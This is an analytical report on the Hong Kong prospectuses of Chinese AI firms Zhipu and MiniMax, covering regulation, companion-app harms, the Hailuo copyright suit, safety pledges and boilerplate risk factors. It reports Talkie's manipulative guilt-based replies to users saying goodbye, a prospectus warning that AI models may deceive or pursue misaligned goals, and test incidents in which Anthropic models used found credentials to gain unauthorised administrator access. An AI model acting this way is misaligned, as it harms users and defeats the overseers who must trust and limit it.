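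Zhipu's structure is much simpler. The listed company, Knowledge Atlas Technology, is a joint stock company established in mainland China, and investors in Hong Kong hold its shares directly. It can hold the licences itself as long as foreigners own no more than half of it. The listing covered only 8.5% of its shares, so it was unlikely to push foreign ownership above that limit.

### Listing approval and bringing the money home

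Both companies had to file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission before listing in Hong Kong. The filing rules, in force since March 2023, apply to mainland companies that list directly, like Zhipu, and to offshore companies whose business is essentially Chinese, like MiniMax. An offshore company's business counts as essentially Chinese if its mainland companies account for more than half of its revenue, profit, total assets or net assets, and if its main operations or most of its senior managers are in China.

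MiniMax had to make the filing even though most of its customers are abroad, because meeting any one of the four financial measures is enough and its managers work in Shanghai. The authorities can block a listing that might endanger national security. After listing, a company has three working days to report a change of control or an investigation by a foreign securities regulator.

MiniMax also has to move money between its Cayman parent and its research teams in Shanghai. The parent can lend to its mainland subsidiaries, within limits and after registering the loan with the foreign exchange authority, or add to their capital. The subsidiaries can pay dividends only from accumulated profits, and each must set aside 10% of its yearly profit until the reserve equals half its registered capital. MiniMax is losing money, so investors have little reason to worry about dividends yet. Zhipu raises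 money directly for its main operating company, so it avoids most of these steps, though it still has to convert foreign currency into renminbi.

In its warning about currency controls, MiniMax writes that "most of our revenue and costs are denominated in Renminbi". This is hard to reconcile with its mostly foreign revenue. The sentence is common in Chinese companies' prospectuses, and MiniMax's lawyers may have copied it from another.

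A Cayman company can also owe 25% Chinese tax on its worldwide income if the authorities decide that it is really managed from China. This would cost MiniMax much only if it started making a profit. The company believes the rule does not apply to it, even though almost all its directors live in China.

### The 2026 changes to the Cybersecurity Law

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, a week before Zhipu's listing. They raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations to RMB10 million and added a commitment to develop AI while strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. China's legislature had passed them in October 2025, so the companies knew about them when they wrote their prospectuses.

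### Rules for AI companions

The CAC published draft rules on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025, between MiniMax's post-hearing draft and its final prospectus. They cover services for the public in mainland China that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, a provider would have to:

- remind users that they are talking to AI, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use
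- get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child
- have a person take over the conversation if a user expresses an intention to commit suicide
- get separate consent before using people's conversations to train models
- carry out a security assessment once it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users

The CAC accepted comments until 25 January 2026, so both companies listed before it had settled the wording.

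The rules matter far more to MiniMax than to Zhipu. Xingye and Talkie together have 20 million monthly users, and Xingye would need an assessment even if it had only 100,000 of them. The consent requirement could also weaken MiniMax's argument that consumer apps improve its models, because many people might refuse to share intimate conversations for training. The rules would not cover Talkie's foreign users.

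MiniMax had anticipated much of this. In the draft prospectus it published six days before the CAC published its own draft, it warned that companions might create "undue emotional dependence", especially among minors, and that it might have to restrict access by age. But it said this requirement might come from "platform operators and other regulators" and did not mention China. Its final prospectus described American state laws that require chatbots to identify themselves and respond to users who talk about harming themselves.

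### The October 2026 draft export controls

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but does not cover letting foreigners use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

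The draft threatens Zhipu's foreign business more directly than MiniMax's, because Zhipu deploys models overseas by installing them on customers' computers in Southeast Asia. It could still install a GLM model that anyone can already download, but an unreleased model or a closed agent system might need a licence. Governments that choose Zhipu because they want control over their own AI may be less enthusiastic if Beijing can refuse them the next version.

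MiniMax mostly sells access through apps and programming interfaces, which the draft does not restrict. The draft could still apply if MiniMax runs an unreleased model on rented servers in Singapore, because the model itself would then have left China, even though customers would only have access to it.

Neither company gave investors much warning of this. Zhipu named only American measures in its risk factor on export controls. MiniMax came closer, saying that governments might "regulate technology exports or imports", but it did not name China there. China had restricted exports of some speech technology and recommendation algorithms since 2020, so further controls were a real possibility. The new controls could also make it harder for MiniMax to move to Singapore as Manus did, since it would need to take its unreleased models and technical knowledge.

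## Harm to users, copyright claims and safety commitments

MiniMax's companion apps, Talkie and Xingye, expose it to claims that its AI has hurt someone. MiniMax counted 147.1 million accounts and devices on the apps from launch to 30 September 2025, with about 20 million active in an average month. ChinaTalk noted that MiniMax describes this audience as young, but the company's user tables give no ages, so investors can't tell how many users are children. The number could be large, since 72% of American teenagers in a 2025 Common Sense Media survey had tried an AI companion and about half of those surveyed used one regularly.

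### What MiniMax admits about companions

In its risk factor on AI safety, MiniMax warns that its products could harm people by "promoting or facilitating self-harm, suicide or other violent conduct", or by making them emotionally dependent. It notes that other AI companies already face lawsuits over users' suicides, and says it could face claims for negligence, wrongful death, product liability, failure to warn users and breaches of consumer protection law.

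MiniMax doesn't name the other companies, but the best-known case involved Character.AI, an American competitor of Talkie. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself sued the company in October 2024. Character.AI agreed to settle her case and several others in January 2026, the month MiniMax listed.

MiniMax has no litigation insurance, so it would have to pay for such a case itself. It also has no insurance against cybersecurity incidents, a serious gap for a company that stores millions of people's intimate conversations.

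In the same risk factor, MiniMax mentions age checks only as something others might require, and says little else about how it protects children. MiniMax also outsources content moderation, according to ChinaTalk. With roughly 72,000 monthly users per employee, it could hardly have handled moderation alone. But outsourcing doesn't transfer legal responsibility, and a contractor who checks messages against a list of banned content may not notice a user slowly becoming dependent on a character.

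Apple removed Talkie from its App Store in certain countries, which MiniMax does not name, from mid-December 2024 to mid-February 2025. MiniMax says that Apple gave no reason and that, to the best of its knowledge, the cause was not a product fault or anything illegal. During those two months MiniMax changed some of Talkie's features to improve "risk management and user experience", and Apple then accepted the new version.

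Daily downloads fell by about 16,800 on average, or roughly a million over the whole period. The daily loss was only around 7% of the about 234,000 new users Talkie and Xingye had gained each day in 2024. A longer removal, or one that included Google's store, would hurt far more.

MiniMax mentions the removal in the middle of its warning about self-harm and emotional dependence, directly after saying that such problems could lead to takedowns. MiniMax's lawyers evidently thought the two subjects belonged together, though this doesn't prove that Apple acted because of such problems.

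### Whether the filing is too cheerful about dependence

ChinaTalk acknowledged that MiniMax mentions some legal risks from companions, but thought the company's lawyers had otherwise "curated a sunny attitude" towards emotional entanglement with AI. This is too harsh a description of the risk factors, which warn of suicide and wrongful death claims.

The criticism is fairer when applied to MiniMax's explanation of those outcomes. The company attributes them to "adverse user behaviours and misuse", which suggests that dependence comes only from using the product wrongly. But someone who becomes dependent on Talkie may be using it as MiniMax hoped, since the company predicts elsewhere that companions will form deep emotional bonds with their users and reports more than 70 minutes of daily use as a success.

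MiniMax also has a financial reason to keep users talking. Most of the two apps' revenue comes from advertising, and MiniMax earns money each time a user views or clicks on an ad, so longer sessions should bring in more.

Research on AI companions has found benefits as well as harms. In experiments led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. That supports MiniMax's view that the apps meet a real need, though the experiments were short and most participants were ordinary adults.

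In a trial published in 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end, and they socialised less with other people. The researchers set the type of conversation but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use. The results may also not apply to companion apps, because ChatGPT isn't designed as one.

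Another 2025 study by De Freitas's team examined 1,200 replies that six companion apps, including Talkie, gave to people who said goodbye. More than half of Talkie's replies were attempts to keep the person in the conversation, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One of the six apps never did this, so developers can avoid it.

This is the best evidence for ChinaTalk's criticism because it concerns what MiniMax's product does rather than how its users behave. It does not show that the replies caused lasting harm, but investors reading about "adverse user behaviours" would not learn that the app itself might encourage such behaviours.

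### The Hollywood lawsuit over Hailuo AI

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a federal court in California on 16 September 2025 over its video generator, Hailuo AI. According to MiniMax's prospectus, the studios claim both direct and secondary infringement. The direct claim is that MiniMax itself made and displayed images of the studios' characters. The secondary claim is that MiniMax is responsible for what its users made, because it knew or should have known about their infringement and benefited from it.

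MiniMax's directors called the copyright claims "without merit in all material respects". They argue that Hailuo only responds to prompts, so the user, not the company, chooses to make the copy. On secondary infringement, they say that Hailuo is a general-purpose tool for lawful uses and that MiniMax gains no direct financial benefit from any infringement.

The directors put the worst case at US$75 million. American law allows a court to award damages within a fixed range for each infringed work, even if the owner can't prove a loss. The studios listed about 500 registered films and television programmes and asked for up to US$150,000 each, the maximum for wilful infringement. The directors expect far fewer works to count, because the same character often appears in many films. The table shows how the total changes with the number of works and the award for each, using 100 works only as an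 illustration.

| Works that count | Award per work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | US$150,000 (maximum if wilful) | US$75 million |
| 500 | US$30,000 (ordinary maximum) | US$15 million |
| 100 | US$150,000 (maximum if wilful) | US$15 million |
| 100 | US$750 (ordinary minimum) | US$75,000 |

MiniMax could afford even the largest of these sums, US$75 million, which it calculated was 4.9% of its available financial resources, including the money it expected from the listing. But that sum is more than four times what Hailuo earned in the first nine months of 2025.

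The total could exceed US$75 million, because the studios could instead ask for their actual losses and MiniMax's profits. They also want their legal fees and a court order restricting Hailuo, and other copyright owners could bring similar cases. MiniMax mentions all of these possibilities, but its directors think a court would probably order it to block particular outputs without restricting the rest of the service.

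In the summary and risk factors, MiniMax describes the lawsuit as being about Hailuo's outputs. The studios are also suing over the use of their films to train the model, according to *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a case note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. This omission is important because MiniMax can filter out requests for Darth Vader, but a filter doesn't change what the model was trained on. MiniMax does warn in general terms that a court might make it remove data and retrain its models, which it calls a "difficult and expensive undertaking".

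On 19 December 2025, before MiniMax listed, the judge threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed since the studios filed it, and gave them ten days to respond. The studios replied that delivering the court papers in China and Singapore could take eight to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*.

The case continued, and two companies in the MiniMax group, one in Shanghai and the other its Singapore subsidiary Nanonoble, then asked the court to dismiss it. They argued that American courts had no authority over them. Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused on 22 May 2026. Loeb & Loeb explain that an application to register the name MINIMAX as a US trademark was enough, at this stage, to show the required connection with the country.

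The judge also accepted that copyright can protect a distinctive character separately from the film it appears in. He found that images made by the studios' lawyers plausibly showed that Hailuo readily copies such characters when asked. The ruling reproduces an example with the *Star Wars* robots R2-D2 and C-3PO, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss of Shanghai Xiyu Jizki Tech* (2026).

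MiniMax's advertising may be the most damaging part of the case against it. The studios say that MiniMax promoted Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", used their characters in advertisements on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram, and paid Instagram users to do the same. Kastner, Baxter and colleagues (2026) comment in *AI Back in Court* that the slogan made a lawsuit from Hollywood unsurprising. The judge found the studios' allegations about the advertising sufficient to support the claim that MiniMax had encouraged users to infringe copyright.

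They also make two of the directors' statements harder to believe. The directors told investors that the studios' characters were not a meaningful reason for people to use Hailuo, but companies usually advertise with things they think customers care about. The directors also said that the facts did not support a finding of wilful infringement, but the studios say they sent MiniMax a letter documenting the problem before they sued, and that MiniMax carried on.

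The court has not decided whether MiniMax infringed the studios' copyrights. When a defendant asks for an early dismissal, the judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the studios "plausibly allege" widespread and intentional infringement. Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) describes the ruling as allowing the claims to go forward.

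The studios can now seek evidence about how MiniMax trained Hailuo, which could conflict with China's ban on giving data to foreign courts without permission. The case could also end in a settlement that includes a licence. MiniMax noted in its filing that copyright owners and AI companies had begun to make licensing deals, probably referring to Disney's December 2025 agreement with OpenAI. It warned that it might not find licensing partners, and that a company with an exclusive licence might sue it too.

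### Open-source licences and released models

MiniMax also faces a copyright risk from the open-source software it uses. Such software is free, but some licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish their own code. MiniMax warns that courts have not interpreted the terms of many open-source licences, so a judge might find conditions that the company did not expect. It might then have to buy a different licence, publish private code, rebuild a product or withdraw it.

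ChinaTalk wondered whether companies might use vague licences against competitors. That is possible, but a company that publishes its own models would be risking its own position by attacking those licences, because it depends on them too. The Hollywood lawsuit is the bigger danger, because MiniMax could replace ordinary software much more easily than it could retrain a video model.

In the same risk factor, MiniMax warns that competitors could use the models it gives away to build rival products. It does not mention misuse there, although someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back.

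### Zhipu's hallucination figures

Zhipu has no companion app on the scale of Talkie, and its safety claims are mostly about accuracy. Its main evidence is GLM-4.5's second place on the hallucination leaderboard that uses misleading questions. For example, a question might ask why a company closed a factory when the supplied text mentions no closure. A good model points out the mistake instead of inventing a reason.

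This ability is useful to Zhipu's customers. A bank that installs GLM to answer questions about its own documents needs the model to indicate when the documents don't contain the answer. But a model can do well on such a test by refusing too often, so the hallucination rate means little without the number of answerable questions it refused. A high ranking also doesn't show how often the model is wrong in ordinary use, where a long report contains many separate claims and an agent can carry a mistake from one step into later ones.

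The test also measures almost nothing about deliberate harm, because a model could answer every question truthfully and still help someone write malicious software. Zhipu warns in its risk factors that flaws, bias or misuse could damage its business and reputation. MiniMax's equivalent list is more detailed and includes deepfakes, disinformation, fake identities and phishing.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

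Zhipu's stronger claim to take safety seriously is that it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. It was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories, as ChinaTalk noted. The British government, which organised the commitments with South Korea, later added MiniMax and another Chinese start-up, 01.AI, to its list, so the signature no longer distinguishes Zhipu from MiniMax.

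The commitments are voluntary and concern severe risks from the most advanced models. Each company promised to:

- assess the risks before and during training, and before releasing a model
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards
- explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds
- refuse to develop or release a model at all if it could not do so
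- publish a safety framework covering these points in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025

They also promised to be open about how outsiders, such as governments and independent experts, take part in the assessments.

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. In December 2025, METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published such frameworks. Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax was among them. Zhipu had therefore missed its deadline, which passed almost eleven months before it listed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, raised Zhipu's grade in its safety index from F to D between July and December 2025. It did not grade MiniMax.

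Zhipu's August 2026 plan to invite outside evaluators moves it somewhat closer to what it promised. The plan would help with openness, but outside testing isn't of much use unless Zhipu decides beforehand which results would stop a release. For example, it would need to have decided whether to withhold a new GLM model if an evaluator found that the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

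MiniMax lists misuse as a principal risk in its annual report, but the listing doesn't commit the company to act, so it is no substitute for a framework either.

### Warnings about losing control of AI

Both companies promised to manage severe risks. MiniMax comes much closer than Zhipu to warning that AI could escape human control, although it was Zhipu that told investors its models might one day become conscious.

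MiniMax warns that complex models may "pursue goals misaligned with user or societal interests". It adds that advanced systems could develop unanticipated abilities, "such as strategic planning or deception", and that competition between developers could make the dangers worse. These are the main points in the argument that people could lose control of AI. Engineers can normally correct a model that has the wrong goals, but a model that can also plan and deceive them might prevent the correction.

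The consequences MiniMax lists are damage to its reputation, attention from regulators and loss of users' trust. It doesn't mention catastrophic harm or a model that resists being switched off. It gives no example from its own models and doesn't say how it would look for deception. This discussion is a small part of a long list of risks. Elsewhere, MiniMax forecasts that AI agents will develop better agents, and presents this as a business opportunity.

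In its risk factors on AGI and on flaws in its models, Zhipu warns about misuse, bias and the possibility that its research will fail. It does not warn there that a successful model might act against people's wishes, although the fourth of its five stages is a model that works "independently of human oversight". ChinaTalk raised a version of this risk as a joke, saying that Zhipu also can't guarantee that sentient machines will want to maximise shareholder value.

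Neither company discusses catastrophe, perhaps partly because risk factors are there to protect a company from claims by disappointed investors. A catastrophe that killed millions of people would also destroy the company, so its lawyers would have little reason to guard against such claims. This doesn't explain why only MiniMax mentions deception and misaligned goals.

Zhipu may have thought the danger too remote to mention, since it couldn't promise to reach the last two stages. But companies regularly include remote dangers in their risk factors, and Zhipu had already described the stages. It may also have had commercial reasons. Many of its customers are Chinese public bodies that want predictable systems, and a competitor could quote a warning about deceptive models when bidding for the same contract. There is no direct evidence for this.

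The difference most likely arose because different lawyers wrote the two documents. MiniMax's passage is general enough to have come from another AI company's filing, and Zhipu's lawyers may have started from an older list of technology risks that included bias and misuse. If so, the difference is weak evidence of which company worries more. Zhipu had signed a pledge about severe risks 19 months before it published its prospectus, so it knew about them.

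## Which risk statements are specific and which are standard wording

MiniMax's lawyers probably adapted parts of its risk factors from a text about another kind of business. MiniMax mentions its "software and hardware integration capabilities" and warns that its margins depend partly on the "number and type of components" it delivers, but it sells apps and access to models, and has no components to deliver. A Chinese computer-vision company that applied to list in Hong Kong in 2026 claims almost the same capabilities in its own warning about expansion, where they make more sense.

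Investors learn less about a company from a warning like this than from one its lawyers wrote for it.

### Why lawyers reuse risk factors

A small group of banks and law firms handles most technology listings in Hong Kong. China International Capital Corporation, for example, sponsored Zhipu's listing and worked on those of MiniMax and 4Paradigm, a Beijing company that sells AI platforms to businesses and listed in 2023. Lawyers usually base a new prospectus on a recent one from the same industry, because this takes less work than writing from nothing and the exchange has already reviewed the old text.

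Directors can be liable for what a prospectus omits, which also encourages long lists of warnings. Lawyers have reason to keep these warnings general, because precise ones can turn out to be wrong or reveal the company's weaknesses to competitors.

The shared wording starts in the opening lines, where MiniMax, 4Paradigm and the other companies compared below all decline to "express a view on the likelihood" of the risks.

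### Three questions to ask

A reader can sort most warnings with three questions:

1. Does the passage name a date, an amount or a party? The detail has to be about the danger itself, so a company's past revenue doesn't count.
2. Does it appear almost unchanged in another company's filing?
3. Would it read differently if another company's name replaced this one's?

Original wording doesn't make a risk statement specific, because a lawyer can write a completely new sentence that would suit any AI company. When the wording matches an older document, that suggests the company borrowed it, while a match with a newer document may mean that others borrowed from the company.

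The comparison texts here come from the draft prospectuses of five Chinese AI companies:

- 4Paradigm, from 2023
- a company selling what it calls cognitive intelligence software, from 2026
- a "decision intelligence" company that analyses data for businesses and government, from 2026
- the computer-vision company, from 2026
- a marketing-software company whose largest customer is the ZhongAn group, with accounts to September 2025

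### Results for six passages

| Passage | Date, amount or party? | Almost unchanged elsewhere? | Different under another name? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing growth (MiniMax) | Only past revenue | Yes | No | Standard |
| Keeping users (MiniMax) | Only user totals | Partly | No | Mostly standard |
| Data laws (Zhipu) | Only laws that apply to everyone | Partly | No | Mostly standard |
| Misuse and misaligned goals (MiniMax) | Only Apple's removal of Talkie | Misuse yes, misaligned goals no | Only the mention of Talkie | Part standard, part new but general |
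| Failure to reach AGI (Zhipu) | No | No | Partly | Unusual but vague |
| US sanctions (Zhipu) | Yes | No | Yes | Specific |

MiniMax's warning about slowing growth is the clearest case of copying. It lists reasons growth might decline, and the filings of 4Paradigm and the cognitive-software company contain much the same list.

| Reason | 4Paradigm, 2023 | MiniMax, 2025 | Cognitive-software company, 2026 |
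|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | "China's overall economic growth" | "macroeconomic conditions" | "macroeconomic conditions" |
| Staff | "accumulation of AI experts in China" | "availability of AI talents" | "availability of AI talents" |
| Demand | "awareness of enterprises to deploy AI applications" | "increasing enterprise awareness to adopt foundation model products" | "increasing enterprise awareness to adopt cognitive intelligence solutions" |

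4Paradigm's version makes sense, because its growth depends on how many businesses know what AI can do for them. With the word "increasing", the statement no longer makes sense, because growth should not slow when more customers have heard of the product. Two sets of lawyers are unlikely to have made this mistake independently, so MiniMax and the cognitive-software company must have used the same source, or the later filing copied the earlier one.

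In this warning, MiniMax gives its revenue for each period, but only to show how fast it has grown. It doesn't say what growth rate it expects or which product's growth might slow first.

The warning about **keeping users** is more specific to MiniMax. 4Paradigm, the cognitive-software company and the computer-vision company all say that keeping customers depends on competitive prices, the strength of their technology and "the effectiveness of our sales and marketing efforts". MiniMax uses a similar heading, but its text begins with its 200 million users and then lists factors such as price, performance and security. That figure is the number of people who have tried the products, and an investor worried about retention would need to know how many stayed.

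MiniMax's list is also about keeping "developers and enterprise customers", who brought in less than a third of its revenue at the time. A warning specific to MiniMax would have started with the risk that users would lose interest in Talkie.

On data laws, 4Paradigm in 2023 and the decision-intelligence company in 2026 use nearly the same heading, ending with "significant legal, financial and operational consequences". Zhipu warns that concerns about its data handling could hurt it "even if unfounded", and the decision-intelligence company's filing has a close equivalent. Sharing those three words is weak evidence of copying, but the warning would suit any company that handles data in China.

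A section with a standard heading can still contain useful information. Under one such heading, 4Paradigm told investors that no authority had investigated its data practices. It also said it had checked itself against the thresholds for a government review of data exports and believed that none applied. Zhipu, which filed later, gave less information about data exports, writing only that "there may be circumstances" in which it sends data abroad.

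MiniMax's passage on **misuse and misaligned goals** combines standard wording with a new warning. It begins by saying that inappropriate use of AI could harm the technology's general acceptance "by the society". 4Paradigm used the same sentence in 2023, including the unidiomatic "the", and the marketing-software company uses it too. MiniMax then warns that advanced systems might deceive people or pursue the wrong goals. The equivalent passages from 4Paradigm, the marketing-software company and the computer-vision company contain no similar warning.

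Someone therefore decided to add the warning about misaligned goals, which makes the passage slightly better evidence of concern at MiniMax than copied wording would be. The evidence is still weak, because the warning includes no incident, test result or model name. The passage mentions Apple's temporary removal of Talkie, but in connection with users' behaviour. The warning would fit equally well in a filing by Zhipu or OpenAI, and MiniMax's lawyers may have taken it from an American company's documents.

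Zhipu's warning about **failing to reach AGI** also builds on a standard one. 4Paradigm, MiniMax and the cognitive-software company all warn that research spending may not "generate corresponding benefits". Zhipu says the same about its research but singles out AGI, which MiniMax's version doesn't mention. Any company pursuing AGI could warn that it may prove unattainable, but the warning that Zhipu may never reach the self-perception and consciousness stages is specific to Zhipu, because those stages are in its own scheme.

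This warning is distinctive but not very useful. Zhipu doesn't say when it hopes to reach any stage, how much it has budgeted for trying, or what result would make it give up. Investors learn that the company has unusual ambitions, but they can't use the warning to tell whether the research is going badly.

Only Zhipu's passage on US sanctions passes all three parts of the test. Zhipu names the Entity List and the bill on remote access to chips, and distinguishes the ten companies in its group that are on the list from the rest. None of this would be true of MiniMax. MiniMax's warning is one item in a list of difficulties of doing business abroad. It mentions the US Commerce and Treasury departments, but any Chinese company with foreign customers could use it. A warning that names a party is therefore not specific if that party hasn't done anything to the company.

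MiniMax's account of the Hollywood lawsuit is specific, giving the filing date, the studios' names and the US$75 million claim. Both companies were most specific about things that had already happened to them. It would have been hard to be vague about these events, since anyone could look them up in the Entity List or the court records.

The test can also keep readers from reading too much into a passage. MiniMax warns that courts have not interpreted many open-source licences, which led ChinaTalk to speculate that AI companies might use vague licences against each other. The marketing-software company gives the same warning and lists the same possible consequences. The passage is therefore not evidence that MiniMax had noticed the danger ChinaTalk describes, though ChinaTalk may be right about it.

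Standard warnings can still be true. Both companies warned in general terms about prices, and price cuts followed in 2026. But the falling cloud margin in Zhipu's accounts would have helped a reader predict those cuts more than either warning.

### What accounting research has found

Researchers have mostly studied risk factors in the United States, where the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required them in annual reports since late 2005. Critics expected companies to fill the new section with boilerplate.

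John Campbell and four other accounting researchers tested this in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014). They counted risk-related words in annual reports from 2005 to 2008 and sorted them into types, such as legal and financial risk. Companies that already faced more risk wrote more about it, and tended to write most about the type they were most exposed to. When a company wrote more than its circumstances would predict, its shares tended to become more volatile. Investors apparently learned something from the risk section as a whole, including its standard wording.

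Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu asked whether specific wording is more useful. For *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, published in 2016, they used software to find the names of people, places and organisations, as well as dates, percentages and sums of money, in US annual reports from 2006 to 2011. Their measure was simple:

Specificity = number of specific names and quantities ÷ number of words in the risk factors

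When a company filed a more specific report, its share price reacted more strongly and analysts were better able to judge how risky the company was. This measure of specificity is close to the first question in the test above, but the software would count every revenue figure in MiniMax's warning about growth, making a copied passage look specific. The other two questions help to correct this weakness.

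Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg's *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses* (2010) is the most relevant study for a new listing. They compared the words in each US prospectus from 1996 to 2005 with those in other recent prospectuses and in earlier ones from the same industry. They treated wording that could be predicted from the other prospectuses as standard, and the rest as informative. Companies with more informative prospectuses set offer prices closer to what the market would pay, so their shares rose less on the first day.

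Hanley and Hoberg's explanation is that banks and lawyers who investigate a company thoroughly write more about it and better understand what it is worth, so the link doesn't mean that better wording leads to better prices. Zhipu's shares rose about 13% on their first day, while MiniMax's more than doubled. That difference fits the pattern if Zhipu's prospectus was more informative, but two listings during an AI boom aren't enough to test the theory.

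Some evidence also supports the critics. Todd Kravet and Volkan Muslu studied US annual reports from 1994 to 2007 and found that share prices became more volatile after companies added risk language. The link was weaker when a company's changes differed from those of its industry peers. Investors may therefore have responded mostly to news about whole industries, which even copied warnings can contain.

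These findings may not carry over well to Hong Kong. Three of the four studies used annual reports, which investors can compare with last year's version and an existing share price. Investors reading a first prospectus have neither. American shareholders, unlike those in Hong Kong, can sue as a group, so companies in the two places have different reasons to warn them. The SEC also publishes the letters in which its staff ask for clearer disclosure, while the Hong Kong exchange's questions to applicants normally stay private. Specific details probably help investors in both places, but the size of the benefit could be quite different.

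### How Anthropic's filing compares

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the American public in October 2026, ten months after the two Chinese prospectuses. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as developing and maintaining "advanced AI" responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The cover doesn't define "advanced AI" or specify how capable a system would have to be. Zhipu and MiniMax are clearer about their goal, because each says which human tasks the AI must be able to do.

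Anthropic is more concrete with investors about what AI might achieve. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes its belief that AI could cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and the major infectious diseases, and its report that Claude has helped discover a molecular machine that might be useful for gene editing. Outsiders could check these claims more easily than whether a model had become conscious.

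Anthropic's warnings go much further than either Chinese company's. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company tells investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic also warns that autonomous systems could act harmfully on a large scale without human intervention, and that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline as they get better at hiding their objectives. It says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

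The warning about humanity would fail the test, since it has no date, amount or party and could apply to any leading AI developer. But *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed actual incidents, in which four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to escape oversight.

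Anthropic's investors therefore have at least some incidents to go on, which MiniMax's investors did not have when they read its warning about deception.

Anthropic's risk factors are also long, filling 93 of 335 pages according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Mills puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Warnings about catastrophe can't explain most of that length, because the risk factors of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, run to 50,400 words.

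A long risk disclosure can also lack frankness. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary business matters and plays down the danger. He also calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate. His criticism is compatible with the more favourable press reports, because Anthropic can say more than any earlier company and still say less than its founders believe.

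American law partly explains why American filings differ from the Chinese ones. Investors who buy newly registered shares can sue over a false statement or a material omission, usually without showing that they relied on the document. Claims under the Hong Kong ordinance depend on reliance. The SEC also tells companies to put generic risks at the end, under a separate heading. American lawyers therefore have reasons to include more risks and to make them specific to the company.

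Anthropic would have found it especially hard to leave catastrophe out of its risk statements. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, Nolan notes. Investors could have used such statements against the company in court if it had said nothing similar when selling its shares. Zhipu and MiniMax had made far fewer public statements that could be used this way.

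The law can't explain every difference in how companies describe their risks. SpaceX, which Ortutay describes as a rival of Anthropic, listed its risks in 38 pages under the same American rules. MiniMax and Zhipu both wrote under Hong Kong rules, but only MiniMax warned that an AI system might deceive people.
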